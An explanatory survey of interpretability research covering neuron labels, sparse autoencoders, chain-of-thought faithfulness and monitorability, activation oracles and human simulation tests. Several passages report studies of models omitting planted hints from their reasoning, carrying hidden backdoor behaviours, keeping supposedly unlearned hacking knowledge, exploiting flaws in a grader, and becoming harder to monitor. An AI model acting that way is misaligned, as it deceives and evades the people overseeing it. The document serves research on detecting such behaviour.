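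$\lVert x - \sum_j z_j d_j \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty for using features, and the researcher sets its size with $\lambda$. In the example, the autoencoder could rebuild (1, 0) as 1 × law. But the three directions add up to zero, so 1.5 × law + 0.5 × Korean + 0.5 × recipe also gives (1, 0). Both have zero error, but the penalty is $\lambda$ for the first and $2.5\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the first, which correctly identifies an English legal text.

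The researcher also chooses how many features the autoencoder may learn. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* describes this number as a "knob", because a larger set of features gives a finer view of the model. A count of features therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice.

An autoencoder also loses information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a language model's predictions become when one layer's activations are replaced with an autoencoder's version of them. They usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda thought this seemed true but warned that such conversions into computing power are hard to do well.

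In 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reported negative results from using sparse autoencoder features in practical downstream tasks, and made research on the autoencoders a lower priority. Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google's parent company, later wrote that people still find autoencoders valuable for exploring and debugging a model, but left open whether they are worth the resources needed to develop them.

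### How researchers score a description

Neurons and features come without labels. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had the language model GPT-4 write descriptions of the neurons in a much smaller model, GPT-2. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example "this neuron activates for military related words".

To score such a description, researchers give a language model only the description and some new text, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each word. For "the general fed the ducks", it might predict 0, 8, 0, 0, 0. If the real activations are 0, 1, 0, 0, 9, the description is poor, even if it sounded sensible. The score measures how closely the predictions follow the real activations over many sentences.

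A simpler test is to predict only whether a neuron is active. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applied this test to a network designed to use few of its neurons at a time. For each of 100 neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description based on the texts that activated the neuron most, then used the description to sort 20 new examples, 10 that activated the neuron and 10 that did not. It sorted 86.6% of them correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This score was 43% higher than the score for an ordinary network that predicted text equally well. One neuron responded to planning verbs, another to the moral at the end of a story, and another to mentions of loud noises.

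A neuron's score depends partly on the model that writes its description. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to describe neurons and published its descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On automated measures, these descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. So an unchanged neuron that nobody could describe in 2023 might get a good score today.

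### The counts that made neurons look unreadable

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls two discouraging early counts. Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the OpenAI project, which Cammarata started, about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure, with descriptions that accounted for more than half of the variation in their activations.

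Anthropic illustrated the problem with a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic then trained an autoencoder that split the 512 neurons in that neuron's layer into more than 4,000 features.

Neurons in image models had also seemed hard to interpret. In InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, one well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers found almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer easy to interpret.

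### Cammarata's case for neurons

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that researchers had misread this evidence. In the essay, which Cammarata calls informal and a working hypothesis, he estimates that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. He estimates that another 7% or so have two related jobs, and that 2–4% are not yet understood.

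Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative signs of its activation. Counting the poles that respond to a single feature makes a model look more interpretable than counting the neurons that do. In the two-neuron example, neuron B's positive pole responds only to Korean and its negative pole only to recipes, although the network stores its features in superposition. If 90% of poles in a real model responded to a single feature and a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have two such poles, and many of those neurons would still respond to two different features. Counting poles separately is reasonable if later layers treat the two signs differently. Heavy superposition would also lower the count, because with many more features than neurons, individual poles would respond to several features.

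In the cleanest comparison, Cammarata retrained the image model InceptionV1 with changes that later engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. Afterward, 99–100% of neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. The result held across versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as all cars, while larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car.

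If networks used superposition to cope with a shortage of neurons, a severe shortage should produce neurons that respond to mixtures of unrelated features. The journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how Cammarata tested this by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable, and each responded to a wider range of patterns than before. One neuron, for curves and rings, replaced ten earlier neurons that had each detected curves at a different angle.

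Cammarata also reinterprets the original examples, arguing that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. A fox's pointed face, a flame and the spray from a fireboat all activate it, while round objects lower its activation. Researchers had taken another group of neurons for dog detectors that also seemed to contain hidden information about cars. On Cammarata's account, these neurons respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera. The training photographs contained far more dogs than cars, and the older method of drawing a neuron's ideal image kept producing dogs. Cammarata adds that no later neuron uses the combination in which the car information was supposedly hidden.

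The V-shape account is persuasive because it makes predictions about foxes and flames that could have been wrong. Cammarata's explanation of mixed neurons, "recursive generalization", is harder to refute. It holds that a neuron starts by detecting one thing and gradually adds others, each related to an earlier one. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. In another illustration, a neuron begins with yellow rapeseed flowers and ends up responding to broccoli, by way of other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields. A person could connect almost any two things this way with enough steps, so the explanation needs evidence that the neuron took those steps during training. Cammarata has watched neurons develop and reports that the pattern held in every case so far.

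The essay acknowledges that the figures depend on what the rater counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, so whether it represents one thing or several depends on how weak an activation the rater counts. Raters can also disagree about whether an idiom and its counterpart in another language are one thing or two. Cammarata, considering only strong activations, puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%, based on fairly small samples. The essay gives a single number mainly because early reviewers wanted one.

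### Testing descriptions against the network

In November, Cammarata's colleagues published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), which examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model. In this kind of model, a component called the router selects a few groups of neurons, called experts, to process each token (a word or part of a word).

The researchers first asked how many neurons the model needs at any moment. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero for each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the occasions when that neuron had similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

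AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in several ways:

- **Detection.** A language model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** They switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could at best repair.
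- **Writing.** A language model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest test. Random text rarely resembles the passages that activate a neuron, so even a vague description can do well. A description can also score highly while omitting something the neuron rarely responds to. One neuron in the study usually responds to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes, and a model told only about Colorado would still classify most passages correctly. Simulation is better evidence because it checks whether the network can work with the activations the description predicts. But it covers strong activations, which are the easiest to describe. Tigges and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most to the model, and acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

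Other work supports using neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, and used neurons to trace circuits. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concluded that many of the features transcoders learn to imitate what a layer computes are neurons "in disguise".

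But a readable neuron is only part of an explanation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number still rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. It also rose in three other families, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

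Ayonrinde and Jaburi wanted the length of an explanation to grow more slowly than the number of weights. These figures are compatible with that, since the largest Gemma 3 model has about 100 times as many weights as the smallest and needs about 20 times as many neurons. But nobody could read 286,000 descriptions to find out why a model produced one word. Explaining that word might require far fewer neurons than keeping the model's predictions intact, or the explanation might describe groups of neurons instead. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for groups that support recurring behaviours.

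The sparsity figure from Tigges and colleagues also excludes one expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%, although 12% was enough if all the neurons were ranked together. The router may also explain some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. If it sent mostly cookery words to one expert, every neuron there would look like a specialist in cookery. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a simple clustering program instead of the router made neurons look almost as selective. This test has not yet been run on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends less on the word itself.

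### What a neuron adds to the output

Researchers usually label a neuron by what activates it. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what it contributes. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. In a language model, each layer reads and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream:

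$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + \sum_i a_i v_i$

Neuron $i$ adds a fixed list of numbers, $v_i$, multiplied by its current activation, $a_i$. To interpret $v_i$, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a technique for finding the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues developed it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

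One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model's output toward "John". It is active for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for questions about the fourth Gospel, whose traditional author is John. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron seems to mix unrelated topics. The automatic description of what activates it, from the database that Choi and colleagues published, does not mention the name.

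Shone and Dunlap used this approach to answer three objections to neurons. One was that neurons mix concepts, but Shone and Dunlap found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Another was that a concept's representation changes from layer to layer. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

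The third objection was that a fact is spread over many neurons. The researchers agree that this is usually true, but found that the neurons involved generally represent related concepts. For 15 of 18 facts, they had to intervene on between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model fail, 新智元 reports. After an intervention on the neurons that help recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model replaced Gabriel García Márquez with Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer. This suggests that the remaining neurons still held related information that people could interpret.

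The 1% figure and the older counts measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. A neuron can respond to many unrelated inputs and still add one concept each time. The "John" example also shows how much depends on the rater, who could call it one word or two unrelated people.

### Neurons against trained detectors

A readable label is more valuable if people can use it. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, and used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

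Neurons have the advantage in this comparison when there are no labelled examples, for instance because nobody knows yet what to look for. An auditing experiment reported by 新智元 tested this situation. Researchers collected 68 small modifications to language models, 58 of which introduced a hidden behaviour such as a false belief or a secret word. The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 tried three times to identify each one. It succeeded in 40% of attempts when it could see only the models' outputs. Its success rate rose to 61% when it could also push a model along the directions that the modification had changed most, and to 75% when it was given neuron readings as well.

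One model talked about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings found it every time. These percentages cover only the 58 models that had a hidden behaviour, so they don't show how often the auditor raised false alarms. The same AI model also graded the answers, although it had descriptions of the real behaviours to compare them with.

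Researchers have also used neurons to study models trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. 新智元 reports that 14 of 23 such models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the hacking questions they had known before, even though some scored close to chance on the ordinary multiple-choice test. In a few of these models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons made some of the suppressed answers the most probable again. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

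### Labels that depend on the text

All these labels depend on the particular texts used to produce them. If the collection had contained no text about tornadoes, the Colorado neuron would have seemed to have a single meaning. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that this dependence matters because people want interpretability largely to anticipate behaviour in situations nobody has seen. The post suggests testing descriptions on gibberish, strings known to make models malfunction, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes, as a minimum standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

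The text that Tigges and colleagues' agents wrote helps a little with this, since it activated neurons more strongly than anything in the collection. It confirms that the described trigger works, but it cannot rule out another trigger that nobody has described, which is what a developer worried about a backdoor is looking for.

Even if neurons are readable, other parts of the network may use superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects the residual stream to store features in something like superposition, but not the neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, good neuron labels and autoencoders for the residual stream could both be useful.

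### Whether features are parts of the network

Many researchers who adopted autoencoders assumed that a network consists of features and that a complete list of them would therefore explain it. Smith called this the "strong feature hypothesis" and criticised it in an essay. Smith later thought the essay should have said outright that the hypothesis is wrong.

One argument concerns how features get their meaning. If a network understands "debt" because it activates a debt feature, something must make that feature mean debt. Saying that the feature understands the concept only raises the same question about a smaller part of the network. Smith thinks a representation gets its meaning from what the network does with it, so researchers should study functions to understand representations, not the other way round.

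Another argument is that a system can follow a rule that no part of it represents. The bank's three-input rule never lends to anyone whose debt is more than two-thirds of their income, because 2 × income − 3 × debt is then negative and the score cannot reach 40. But the formula contains no variable for this limit, so someone who labelled every part correctly would still have to work out how the parts combine to find it. Similarly, a large network might tend to deceive people without having a neuron or feature that represents this tendency.

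Smith accepts that networks represent some things as directions but disputes that they represent everything important this way, citing research showing that some features need more than one dimension. The circles in networks that do clock arithmetic are an example. Anthropic researchers, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, answered that they could adapt most of their methods to features with several dimensions, and that they care more about whether features combine by addition. Smith's response to this kind of answer is that a vaguer definition of "feature" can save the hypothesis but also makes it harder to test.

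The criticism also applies to neurons, though less directly than to autoencoder features. Neurons certainly exist, so nobody has to assume that a second network found real parts. But a given neuron may not represent anything, and people who understand neurons one by one may still not understand what the network does. Tigges and colleagues trace where a neuron's activation comes from and where it goes, which is closer to the kind of study Smith recommends than only listing the words that activate it.

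### The model, the tools or the raters

The reported shares of readable neurons, 1.7% in 2023 and about 90% in 2026, aren't directly comparable. The 2023 figure counts whole neurons in GPT-2 and relies on a numerical test of descriptions written by GPT-4. The 2026 figure counts each neuron's poles separately in a newer and much larger model, and relies on a judgement about whether each pole has one main function. Because the unit and the test changed along with the model, the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase comes from the model.

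Some of the rise in readable neurons in image models clearly comes from changes to the models' architecture. Cammarata's retrained network had the same size and training data as InceptionV1, but its last layer became readable after changes to the architecture. Better tools also account for some of the rise, since 高 reports that even the original InceptionV1 is much more readable with current methods. Tools can also make a neuron seem harder to understand than it is. Cammarata's tool attributed several unrelated functions to the Titanic neuron because it examined only the preceding text, and missed that the neuron often detects that "boat" is about to come next.

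To separate these causes in language models, researchers could apply the 2026 tools and criteria to GPT-2 and the 2023 test to Qwen3-32B. They could also ask raters to judge real neurons mixed with random directions, without telling them which is which. This control matters because automatic descriptions can score well even on features from untrained networks. Tigges and colleagues compared neurons with random directions, but the 90% estimate comes from Cammarata's separate audits of another model. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test that estimate.

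## Tests of explanations that models give in words

A description such as "responds to Colorado" covers one neuron. A language model can also write an account of how it reached an answer, which readers can follow without knowing what a neuron is. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have trained separate models to turn another model's activations into text.

When asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 cm, a model may first write that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, then add the sides to get 30 cm. Researchers call such steps a chain of thought. A language model writes one token at a time and reads everything before it, so writing "13" can help it get to 30. This makes written reasoning more promising as an explanation than a justification added afterwards, and many researchers treat it as showing how the model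 works. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, estimated that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret models. So did 17 of the 27 papers on autonomous systems.

### Planting a hint

A model can write one line of reasoning and rely on something else. To test for this, researchers ask a multiple-choice question and note the model's answer, say B. They then ask it again with a hint, such as a line claiming that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention it. The usual score is

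$\text{mention rate} = \dfrac{\text{switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}.$

Chen and colleagues (2025) ran tests of this kind on models trained to reason at length. According to Barez and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one case, a trigonometry question came with a hint that the answer was 4. The model worked through several steps to get a cosine of 0.8, wrote that 4/5 is 0.8, and concluded that the answer was 4.

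Chua and Evans found a higher rate for DeepSeek-R1, 59%, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has no such training in reasoning. The gap between 39% and 59% for R1 suggests that the rate depends a good deal on the hints and questions. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier tests and likewise describes faithfulness as varying with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

Researchers can also shorten the reasoning, paraphrase it or insert a mistake, then see whether the answer changes. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model still answers 12 after someone deletes "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning about √144. The answer therefore didn't need that step. But the model may have used the step the first time and relied on memory only once it was gone. Researchers face the same problem when they remove parts of a network, because other parts can take over.

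### The case against written reasoning

Barez and colleagues set three conditions for faithful reasoning. The steps should be sound, they should influence the answer, and together they should include everything relevant that influenced it. The hint tests show failures of the last condition. For the first two, Barez and colleagues cite cases where a model wrote that a triangle's longest side was 16, then used the correct value of 13 without comment. Following the written steps would have given the wrong perimeter, so the model must have done some of the calculation outside them.

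They think this is likely to persist because a transformer does many things in parallel, while a written argument is a single sequence. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, adds 36 and 59 partly by recalling roughly what numbers of that size add up to, and partly by calculating. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying digits, as schools teach. (That was a reply to a later question, so it is evidence about how models describe themselves more than about the reasoning they write before answering.)

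The first condition that Barez and colleagues set seems out of place. If a model relies on a bad argument and writes that argument down exactly, the explanation is perfectly faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, and it is useful because it exposes the mistake. Barez and colleagues would have to call it unfaithful. Their third condition is more important, but they don't want to apply it too strictly. They accept that reasoning can leave out internal details and still tell people enough about a task.

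*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, since any short text must omit something. When given more room to write, models mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings. These models were fairly small, with 3 to 8 billion weights, so the figure may not hold for the ones that Chen and colleagues tested. The argument also has a limit, because leaving out a hint that decided the answer is much worse than leaving out how the model multiplies.

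### When a model has to write things down

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave a different reply in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), which compares written reasoning to a scratchpad. A model can use the hint "the answer is A" without a scratchpad, so it is no surprise if the hint never appears there. On this view, the important question for safety is whether the scratchpad reveals reasoning too complicated to do without it, such as planning sabotage.

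To test this, METR measured how confident a model was in a hinted answer before it had written anything. For three hints copied from Anthropic's earlier tests, every model was at least 99% confident. METR then devised hints that were harder to work out at a glance. One gave the answer, 4,056, as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR also replaced the multiple-choice questions with maths problems that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts, so that a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint.

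In 21,272 runs where the model could not use the hint without writing out its reasoning, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither mentioned the hint nor showed the steps for working it out. This standard is looser than the one in the earlier tests. If the hint is "7 + 8 × 2", a model passes if it writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adds 7, because it shows the steps even though it invented the dream. When METR required models to acknowledge the hint, they often failed, including on hard hints.

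Reasoning that meets the looser standard is enough to detect whether a model used a hint. METR gave another model the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not the hint, and asked whether the first model had used one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a hint and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did about as well on the easiest hints, where the reasoning was often unfaithful in the strict sense. However, the models being tested ignored many of the hints more than 85% of the time, so METR used an unnatural prompt to get them to use the hints. This prompt may have made them more open about the hints than usual.

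METR and Barez et al. can therefore both be right. A bank's investigator might tell from a loan officer's clumsy cover story that the officer broke the rules, but not why.

A person can follow a model's written reasoning without knowing how it affected the answer. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, have a language model score reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). Several leading models scored well. But a model that had simply remembered the answer could get full marks on both by writing out a textbook proof. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step influenced the answer, then tried to identify the influential steps from the text alone. This worked reasonably well when the answer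 was wrong, but hardly at all when it was right.

### Written reasoning in late 2026

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a large group of researchers described written reasoning as a promising but imperfect way to watch for misbehaviour, and warned that developers might lose it through their own design decisions. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning will find it hard to hide anything there.

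By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that models would become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable. Better initial training lets them solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and later training can give them more control over what they write. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

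METR's argument covers only tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, so it covers less as models improve. Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. This training made reasoning more useful to monitors in three models whose reasoning had deteriorated. The reward doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because reasoning that merely announced the answer in advance would carry a lot of information about the output without showing how the model reached it.

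### Training a model to read activations

Researchers can avoid relying on what a model writes by giving its activations to a second language model. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to take activations as input and answer questions about them. Training requires questions with known answers. For example, researchers can instruct a model to steer a conversation towards quantum mechanics, record its activations, and train the oracle to answer that the assistant is talking about quantum mechanics. Karvonen and colleagues also trained the oracles on classification tasks and on predicting the text around an activation. Oracles with more varied training did better on unfamiliar questions. When a model was playing Taboo and had to make the user guess the word "tree" without saying it, one oracle identified both the word and the aim of the game.

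However, the most important cases are those where nobody knows the answer. Anthropic explains in its public account of a newer method that researchers can't directly check whether a description of an activation is accurate, because they don't know what the activation encodes. The method instead tests whether the description is good enough to rebuild the activation.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two models, both of which start as copies of the one they want to explain. The verbaliser $V$ receives an activation $h$ and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor $R$ receives only those paragraphs and has to produce the original list of numbers. Training makes the average error

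$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$

as small as possible. The verbaliser tries out several texts for an activation and learns to favour those that lead to a better reconstruction. To report the quality, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$\text{share explained} = 1 - \dfrac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$

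A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

In the network that stored three features in two neurons, a Korean legal text produced the activations (0.5, 0.87). If the verbaliser writes "a legal text in Korean", the reconstructor might return (0.4, 0.8), for a squared error of only 0.015. If the verbaliser writes "a recipe", the reconstructor returns (−0.5, −0.87) and the error is about 4, so training would soon eliminate that description. If the verbaliser writes "a Korean legal text about fishing rights", a good reconstructor ignores the last three words because this network has no way to represent fishing. The error stays at 0.015, so the check may not penalise an invented detail in a text that is otherwise right.

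It also doesn't require the text to mean what it seems to mean. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early experiments the text turned into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. To check for a code, they then paraphrased the texts, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. But Claude had written the summaries by imagining what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text, so the verbaliser began by learning what sounds plausible.

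### What the texts revealed and invented

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The autoencoder's texts repeatedly mentioned a Russian-speaking user well before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in their original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

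They also intervened on the model while it was completing a rhyme for "grab it". The text suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit", so they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the text and changed related words too. They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited texts into activations, then added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

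Another series of experiments examined whether a model takes a situation to be a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the texts referred to testing in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model's own writing never mentioned it. The rate fell or stayed level when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Such readings are now of interest for monitoring, but they can miss things. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model's own writing mentioned being tested more often than the texts did, partly because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

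Many specific claims in the texts were false. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. False claims did not become rarer with training.

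A claim can be false about the passage and still true about the activation, since the model may well have associated Korean records with that chronicle. The passage alone cannot show whether it did. There is also nowhere to look up whether a model "suspects a test". The verbaliser is a capable language model and may add inferences that the original model never made. In one audit, AI agents with access to an autoencoder worked out that a model had learned to exploit known flaws in the system that graded it. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of that model, so some of what it wrote could have come from its own weights instead of the activation it was given.

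Activation oracles have similar faults, and they can invent explanations based on the question they are asked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their own oracles' scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a model's response to a request for help with bypassing electronic locks, invented a theory about memorable brand names. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, as anyone who read the text could. Its answers would then be right without revealing anything about how the model had interpreted the text.

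### Two accounts of one answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but a line of code in its instructions gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers. The model answered 42. It always gave an odd number when that line was removed and almost always gave an even one when it was included, so the line works like a planted hint. The model never mentioned the reward in its output, which would count as a failure in the hint test. METR would expect this omission, because a model doesn't need a scratchpad to notice that even numbers are rewarded.

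The autoencoder's text mentioned that even numbers earned a reward. It also described the model as suspecting a test and weighing both odd and even answers. The mention of the reward is limited evidence on its own, because the reward was in the instructions and the verbaliser might have recovered it from there. The researchers therefore changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the text and used the difference between the two versions to alter the activation at one token, immediately after the line of code. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. The edit had not mentioned odd numbers, so it seems to have changed how the model treated the reward. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

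If interpretability is a property of the model, neither written reasoning nor the autoencoder's text provides it, since Claude's weights are as hard to follow as before. Written reasoning comes closer, because the model reads it back and it becomes part of the calculation. The autoencoder's text affects the model only if someone converts it into activations and inserts them.

People who define interpretability as a person's understanding could accept both kinds of text most readily, because both are in plain language. Under Barbiero and colleagues' definition, the reader must also arrive at the model's output. Emmons and colleagues' measure of coverage is close to that requirement. Someone who saw only the user's request would have expected an odd number. The autoencoder's text would have made them less sure, but it described the model as undecided, so they could not have confidently predicted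 an even number, let alone 42.

The view that interpretability is a property of an explanation sets the strictest standard of evidence, and it lets people accept one sentence of a text and doubt the next. "Even numbers are rewarded" has some support as part of an explanation of the answer 42, because changing it changed the answers. The claim that the model suspected it was being tested came from the same text and is just as easy to read, but the reward experiment did not check that claim.

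## Experiments on whether people can predict and correct a model

People can find a description of a model easy to read and still learn nothing about the model. If interpretability means that a person understands the model, researchers have to test people. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that researchers mostly relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

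They proposed three levels of evaluation. At the most demanding level, experts use the explanations in their real work, such as diagnosing patients, and researchers check whether the experts make fewer errors. The middle level uses lay people and a simplified task, which costs less and allows larger samples. The last level involves no people, and researchers score models on a stand-in for understanding, such as the number of inputs a model uses. The bank, for example, could count the bad loans its officers approve when they have explanations, ask members of the public to guess the network's decisions, or count the network's weights.

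Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted findings at each level of evaluation to inform the others. Counting a model's weights is a sensible measure of interpretability only if experiments have shown that people understand models with fewer weights better, and a simplified task is useful only if it keeps what matters in the real one.

### How a simulation test works

Many experiments with people use a simulation test, in which a person predicts what the model will output, whether or not that output is right. In forward simulation, the person predicts the output for a new input. In the usual form of counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, and predict what the model will do after a change to the input. The benefit of an explanation is

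$\text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without them}.$

A badly designed test can make explanations seem helpful when they are not. If the explanation of an application includes the model's score, people can read the model's prediction from it. If the network is right 90% of the time, people who know the right answers can predict its output 90% of the time without knowing anything about the network. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) therefore tested forward simulation on cases that had not been explained, chosen so that the model was wrong on half of them. It also required people to answer every question, because some explanations apply to only a few cases, and compared the results with those from showing the same examples without explanations.

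### Guessing apartment prices

The largest of these experiments used very simple models. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 3,800 people online to estimate what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for. They think nobody can measure interpretability directly, so they varied two things that supposedly affect it, the number of inputs and whether people could see the model's weights, and recorded what people did.

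Everyone with a model saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same prediction from the model. For some participants the model used all eight facts, and for others only two. Half saw the weights and half saw only the prediction. The two-input model was

$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000.$

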